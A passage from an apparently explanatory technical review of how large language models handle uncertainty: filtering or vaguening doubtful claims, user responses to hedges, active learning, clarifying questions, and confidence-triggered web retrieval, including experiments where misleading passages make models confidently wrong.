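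Requiring a 90% chance that every claim in a text is right can force a system to cut most of the text. Suppose a biography has 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. All 20 are right only about 36% of the time. If the system can't tell which claims are weaker, it must cut the biography to two claims to reach 90%. A good confidence signal would let it keep more by removing the weak claims first.

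*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee is also an average over prompts. A system could meet a 90% target even if 98% of its replies about landmarks were free of errors but only 82% of its replies about inventions were. Dropping claims is also little use for a short answer, which may contain only one claim.

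### Making claims less specific

Jiang and colleagues' method makes doubtful claims vaguer. They sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, grouped them by meaning and started with the most common group. They then added the groups closest to it, one step at a time, and had GPT-4o write a claim that covered each larger set. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the claims broadened from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". They used questions with known answers to choose how many samples a claim must cover to reach a target accuracy.

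On new questions, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range. Jiang and colleagues also report that a small model became more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Their grading accepted vaguer answers, while GPT-4o's published score of 38.2% is for specific ones, so the result does not show that the small model had more factual knowledge.

Making a claim vaguer can remove nearly all of its useful information. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of required confidence. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level shown, but at a middle level it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which would be hard to prove false but tells the reader almost nothing.

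Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measured how much content each approach keeps. They define the information in a claim as

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\ln|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\ln|\mathcal{E}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of things of the relevant type in the database Wikidata and $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number that fit the claim. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, and deleting the claim keeps none.

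Their method splits a reply into separate claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For any claim below the confidence threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the results into a new text.

Goren and colleagues compared making claims vaguer with deleting them, using five models, including GPT-5.2, on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas. They plotted error rate against the amount of information retained and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. For GPT-5.2's biographies, making claims vaguer gave an area 36% smaller than deleting them. The average reduction across the five models was 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions.

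They also used 30% of the prompts to choose a threshold for a target error rate, and the actual rate on the remaining prompts was usually close to the target. Their target limits the share of claims that are false, so a reply can meet it and still contain an error. This makes it less demanding than Mohri and Hashimoto's target and helps to preserve content.

Unlike a hedge, a less specific answer doesn't show the reader that the model was in doubt. A reader who sees "Born in England" can't tell that the model had a town in mind but was unsure of it. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users when a system has made claims vaguer. The method also doesn't change a false claim if the model is confident in it.

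### Do readers heed hedges?

*Relying on the Unreliable* found that readers seldom rely on hedged answers. Rejecting those answers helps readers only if the hedged answers are the wrong ones.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested 210 people with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI system places it on a board the person can't see. Participants read the AI's message and judged whether it had placed the right piece. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements. With the revised messages, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones.

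These hedges were unrealistically accurate, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong. In another condition, they based the hedges on the model's own stated uncertainty, which separated right placements from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Participants deferred to these hedges too, but made no better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good. Participants judged recordings and could not ask the AI anything, so people in a live game might recover from some of these mistakes.

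Hedges can still help. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and others (2024), first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with an AI's answers and made their own answers more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed it, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice. Users who see a model's mistakes may therefore learn to discount its stated confidence.

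People can be almost as confident in their own decisions when an AI is uncertain as when it is certain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low.

How a system displays uncertainty also affects whether people check its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens, on the relations between parts of an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. Marking relations made people less confident in their own final answers, but they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. Some seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

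## Using uncertainty to ask, search and learn

A model that lacks an answer can try to get it instead of declining or hedging. It could search the web for Adam Kalai's birthday, or ask which version of *Annie* the user means. In active learning, a learner uses its uncertainty to choose which information to obtain. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) contrasts this with passively receiving examples that someone else has picked.

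Uncertainty can help decide which training examples people should label, what a language model should ask the user, and when it should search for evidence. Training on new labels changes the model's weights and can affect its answers to everyone, while a user's reply or a search result normally affects only the current conversation. Some researchers therefore reserve the term "active learning" for choosing examples to label, but all three uses depend on the same kind of uncertainty signal.

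### How much an answer would teach

High uncertainty alone is a poor reason to pay for a label, because no label makes the next coin toss more predictable. The 2011 paper instead scores each question by how much its answer should reveal about the learner's parameters:

$$\text{information gain}(x) = H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big]$$

This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It equals the epistemic part of total uncertainty.

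Suppose a learner consists of two sub-models that it trusts equally, and it must decide which yes-or-no questions to send to an expert.

| Case | Chance of "yes", sub-model A | Chance of "yes", sub-model B | Entropy of average prediction | Average entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident disagreement | 95% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Both unsure | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
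| Confident agreement | 95% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Total uncertainty does not distinguish sub-models that disagree from sub-models that are both unsure, because the average prediction is 50% in both cases. But a label is worth requesting only when they disagree. If the expert then answers "yes", the learner can raise its trust in sub-model A from 50% to 95%. If both sub-models had predicted 50%, the answer would fit them equally well, so the learner's trust would not change. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives the formula as the expected fall in uncertainty about the parameters. In the example, that uncertainty falls from 0.69 to 0.20, which gives the same 0.49.

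The criterion has two weaknesses that matter for language models. If the sub-models all confidently give the same wrong answer, the learner never requests a label for that question, and the stable error persists. If each sub-model instead spreads its probability evenly over all 365 possible birthdays, the information gain is zero, even though a label would supply the missing date. The criterion works as intended only if the sub-models represent the different answers that could be true.

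### Choosing what people label

Much recent work on active learning for language models concerns reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of two replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the task as choosing each comparison to make the reward model as accurate as possible within a fixed labelling budget. This requires estimating the reward model's uncertainty, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reduces the computation by freezing the language model and estimating uncertainty only for a small final component with about 512 parameters.

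Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead update their estimate of the reward model and its uncertainty as each comparison arrives. They report that their method needed fewer comparisons and was better calibrated than other Bayesian methods, but they tested it on control tasks, not text, and did not measure hallucination. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used real preference datasets and proved a guarantee about the number of labels needed, but that guarantee does not cover invented facts either.

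Learning people's preferences from fewer labels does not necessarily make a model more truthful. If raters prefer plain answers to hedged ones, a reward model that needs fewer labels will learn that preference sooner too. The number of labels saved also depends on the initial model. *RewardUQ* (2026) suggests that most earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling than from a generic pretrained one.

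In *Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured hallucination. In their method, a model summarises a pool of documents, a person corrects a chosen few, and the model trains on the corrections before the next round. The method targets three kinds of error. A summary of a report on floods in southern Mexico might place the floods in the north, state that they caused the rain, or add a state of emergency that isn't in the report.

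Three automatic detectors score each summary, one for each kind of error. The method picks summaries with bad scores, but also favours those whose mix of errors differs from the ones already corrected. Otherwise, the most common kind of error could take up the whole budget. For Flan-T5 Small, an old and very small model, the results on one set of news articles were:

| How the method chose documents | Factual consistency score | Overlap with reference summary |
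|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.8 | 13.8 |
| Varied documents | 76.6 | 14.6 |
| Worst detector scores | 82.3 | 15.4 |
| Worst scores and varied errors | 87.5 | 16.6 |

The factual consistency score comes from one of the detectors used to choose the examples, so part of the gain may reflect that detector's criteria. Overlap with reference summaries, a more independent check, also improved, but by less. The scores also count any unsupported statement as an error, even if it is true.

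The method does not use the model's own uncertainty, so this is evidence for choosing examples carefully but not for choosing them by uncertainty. Xia and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which uncertainty was a poor guide for text generation. In one, on summarisation, choosing by uncertainty did worse than choosing at random. The other suggested that uncertainty is hard to measure when a task has no single right output.

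### Choosing a question for the user

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs*, argue that a model cannot become fully calibrated without interaction. Their theorem builds on Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once in the training data. Leaving out small terms, it states

$$\text{calibration error} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{error rate}$$

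Calibration error here is the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the true distribution. Li and colleagues call the error rate "aleatoric uncertainty", although it includes mistakes that more knowledge would fix.

The theorem essentially rearranges the earlier lower bound on errors, so a model that makes enough errors can satisfy it with no calibration error. The theorem does not include interaction, and a conversation cannot change how often a fact occurred in the training data, so support for interaction has to come from the experiments.

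In one experiment, models tried to solve detective puzzles by questioning a second model that had the full case file. Calibration error started above 0.5 and fell to about 0.2 within roughly ten turns. Some improvement is to be expected when each reply can reveal part of the solution. The harder problem is choosing good questions, for which Li and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. The model writes 10 to 15 candidate questions.
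2. For each candidate, it guesses several times how the user would reply.
3. A second model, whose prompt contains the user's true intention and the right answer, also replies several times.
4. The system groups the replies by meaning and measures how much the two sets differ.
5. It asks the question with the largest difference, adds the reply to the conversation and repeats the process.

The rule favours questions whose replies the model predicts worst. In two models of 7–8 billion parameters, the rule reduced calibration error in fewer turns than asking a random candidate question or letting the model choose one. The model's own choices were sometimes worse than random ones. On TruthfulQA, where the questions asked for claims to be verified, Qwen2.5 7B's error measure after five turns was 0.13 with the rule, 0.20 with random questions and 0.22 with the model's own choices.

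However, a real chatbot could not carry out step 3. In the paper's main example, a user asks "Who is the present game minister of india?" but actually wants the tenth minister of youth affairs and sports. The rule leads the system to ask whether the user means the current minister or a past one. This is an odd question for someone who wrote "present", but it scores well because the second model's prompt contains the hidden intention. The results therefore show how much a well-chosen question can help, but they don't show that a chatbot could find it. Another limitation is that language models played the users.

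Information gain suggests asking the question whose plausible replies would change the answer most, a rule that needs no hidden information. For "Who played Annie?", asking about the year separates the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, while asking whether the user likes musicals does not. A question is unnecessary if every plausible reply leads to the same answer. Li and colleagues did not compare their procedure with such a rule.

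### Ambiguous question or missing knowledge?

A model has to work out why it is uncertain before it asks the user or searches. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs an instruction that has several valid readings with a request for clarification, since a search would not reveal which reading the user intended. If the model is missing an obscure fact, asking is unlikely to help, because a user who has just asked about that fact probably doesn't know it.

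*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could tell these situations apart. Each model had to answer a question, label it "data uncertain" if it was ambiguous or incomplete, or label it "model uncertain" if the answer was beyond the model's abilities. "Model uncertain" was the correct label for any answerable question that the model failed to answer, so the correct labels differed between models.

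The scores below are for questions that depend on knowledge, and the models had no search tool. Each F1 score combines how many cases a model caught with how often its label was right. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Model | Right answers | F1, faulty questions | F1, own limits | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 78 | 67 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 74 | 67 | 71 |
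| GPT-5 mini | 2% | 70 | 49 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 72 | 29 | 51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5% | 70 | 4 | 37 |
| Random label every time | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "Data uncertain" every time | 0% | 67 | 0 | 33 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models recognise faulty questions reasonably well but struggle to recognise their own limits. The first claim is doubtful, because a model that blamed every question would score 67, close to what most of these models achieved. A low score for recognising limits could mean that the model blamed the question or that it gave a wrong answer without using either label. Gemini 3 Flash got far more questions right than the others, so it may have lost points mainly by guessing.

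The researchers' examples show that models do confuse their own limitations with flaws in the question. One example is a question about which joke editors removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. The question is clear, but models that lacked the answer often called it vague, which would lead a chatbot to ask for clarification needlessly. Models made the opposite mistake on a problem about two chocolate makers that omitted a necessary quantity. They introduced symbols for the missing values and then attributed the difficulty to their own reasoning, though no search or calculation could have supplied the number.

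Models trained to reason often did worse. On mathematics, the ordinary version of the large Qwen3 model scored 85 for recognising its own limits, while the reasoning version scored 0, although their accuracy was almost the same (79% and 80%). All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Training can improve these scores. Ren and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems so that some were extremely hard and others lacked the information needed to solve them. They rewarded models for correct answers and correct labels, and penalised all other replies except those stating that the problem was beyond the model's ability. In reasoning mode, Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 33 to 64 on mathematics and from 48 to 63 on knowledge questions, which were not part of its training. Its accuracy did not fall.

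Even a correct label doesn't always determine what to do next. For example, one of the faulty questions is about what people born deaf hear when they think. Clarification from the user would not give it a single right answer, so the best reply is to explain why there isn't one.

### Searching when confidence is low

In the earlier filtering example, the system withheld 40 low-confidence answers, 12 of them right, and gave 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Suppose it instead searches for answers to those 40 questions. It finds the right answer for 32, nothing useful for 5 and misleading text for 3. If it follows whatever it finds and declines to answer when it finds nothing useful, it gives 86 right answers and 9 wrong ones in total.

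Searching helps much more than abstaining here, but it changes the mix of errors. Six wrong answers remain because the model's confidence was too high to trigger a search, and three come from the text it found. The model also searched needlessly on 12 questions it had already answered correctly.

*Deep Research* (2025) lists several signals that systems use to decide when to search: low token probabilities, disagreement between models or languages, internal activations and stated confidence. It also lists reinforcement learning that teaches a model when to search and what to search for. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared a broad range of methods and found that simple uncertainty signals could be competitive.

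*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested the use of stated confidence to decide when to retrieve information, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a provisional answer and its confidence in that answer. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again. The researchers used 3,000 questions from six datasets and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the reference answer.

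| When the system searched | Mean score | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always | 0.467 | 5.0 | 1,202 |
| For randomly chosen questions | 0.459 | 3.9 | 1,037 |
| When confidence was low | 0.483 | 4.0 | 1,540 |

Using the model's confidence to decide when to search retrieved 20% fewer passages than always searching and scored slightly higher, but it used 28% more tokens because the model first had to give a provisional answer. The evidence for the higher score is weak. Only three of the 18 comparisons, one for each model on each dataset, showed a statistically significant difference, and one of those three favoured always searching. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 searched for every question under both policies, yet scored 0.015 higher under the confidence policy. Choosing when to search cannot explain that difference, which is nearly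 as large as the average gain.

Overconfidence made it hard to set a confidence threshold below which the models should search. GPT-5.5's stated confidence averaged 85%, but its final answers exactly matched the reference 36% of the time. The figures were 88% and 38% for Gemini, and 66% and 23% for Claude. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, so the real gaps are smaller. After trying thresholds on separate questions, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Gemini search whenever they stated less than 100% confidence, and Claude whenever it stated less than 90%.

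Even so, Gemini searched too little on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. It searched for 45% of the questions and scored 0.368, compared with 0.415 when it always searched. GPT-5.5 searched too much on TriviaQA. It searched for 96% of the questions, although it scored almost the same when it always searched (0.746) as when it never did (0.744).

Low confidence is only a rough guide to whether a search will help. A search is worthwhile when the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the resources it uses, and that improvement also depends on whether the documents contain the fact. Stated confidence predicted only weakly which answers would improve (AUROC 0.63). The system found passages by matching words in small collections of 6,000 to 18,000 documents, so a full web search could give different results.

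### Wrong answers from misleading text

Retrieved text can also make answers worse. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, always searching lowered Gemini's score on one dataset from 0.530 to 0.505. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) studied how false text affects a model's confidence. They asked three models with 7–12 billion parameters the same questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a version of that passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. They sampled 15 answers each time.

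The models answered many questions correctly nearly every time when given correct passages, but misleading passages often made them answer incorrectly nearly every time. An error that varied between samples can therefore become consistent, and repeated sampling will not reveal it.

The researchers then examined questions that a model usually got right without a passage and usually got wrong with a misleading one. The misleading passage made the uncertainty scores more concentrated at low values, although a conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge should ideally make the model less certain. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B named Joe Biden as the US president without a passage. When the prompt stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model adopted the false name, and the gap between the raw scores of its two leading tokens grew from 4.8 to 13.2.

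This measure probably overstates how certain the models were of their whole answers, because it averages only the least uncertain tokens in each reply. Some of these tokens may be words copied from the passage, which are easy to predict. Copying also helps to explain the danger, because a model can be rightly certain of what a passage contains, and its token probabilities will then be high whether or not the passage is true.

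Zhou and colleagues propose probes on the model's activations as a better warning. On TriviaQA, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of 0.78–0.82, slightly above the 0.77–0.81 for token probabilities, though the advantage was larger on some other questions. The misleading-passage experiment used different datasets, so the reported scores do not show that probes can detect errors caused by false text.

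A system could also compare the model's answers with and without the retrieved text and warn the user when a confident answer changes. The warning would not show which answer to believe. Qwen's original answer, Joe Biden, was out of date, so an accurate news report should also have changed it.
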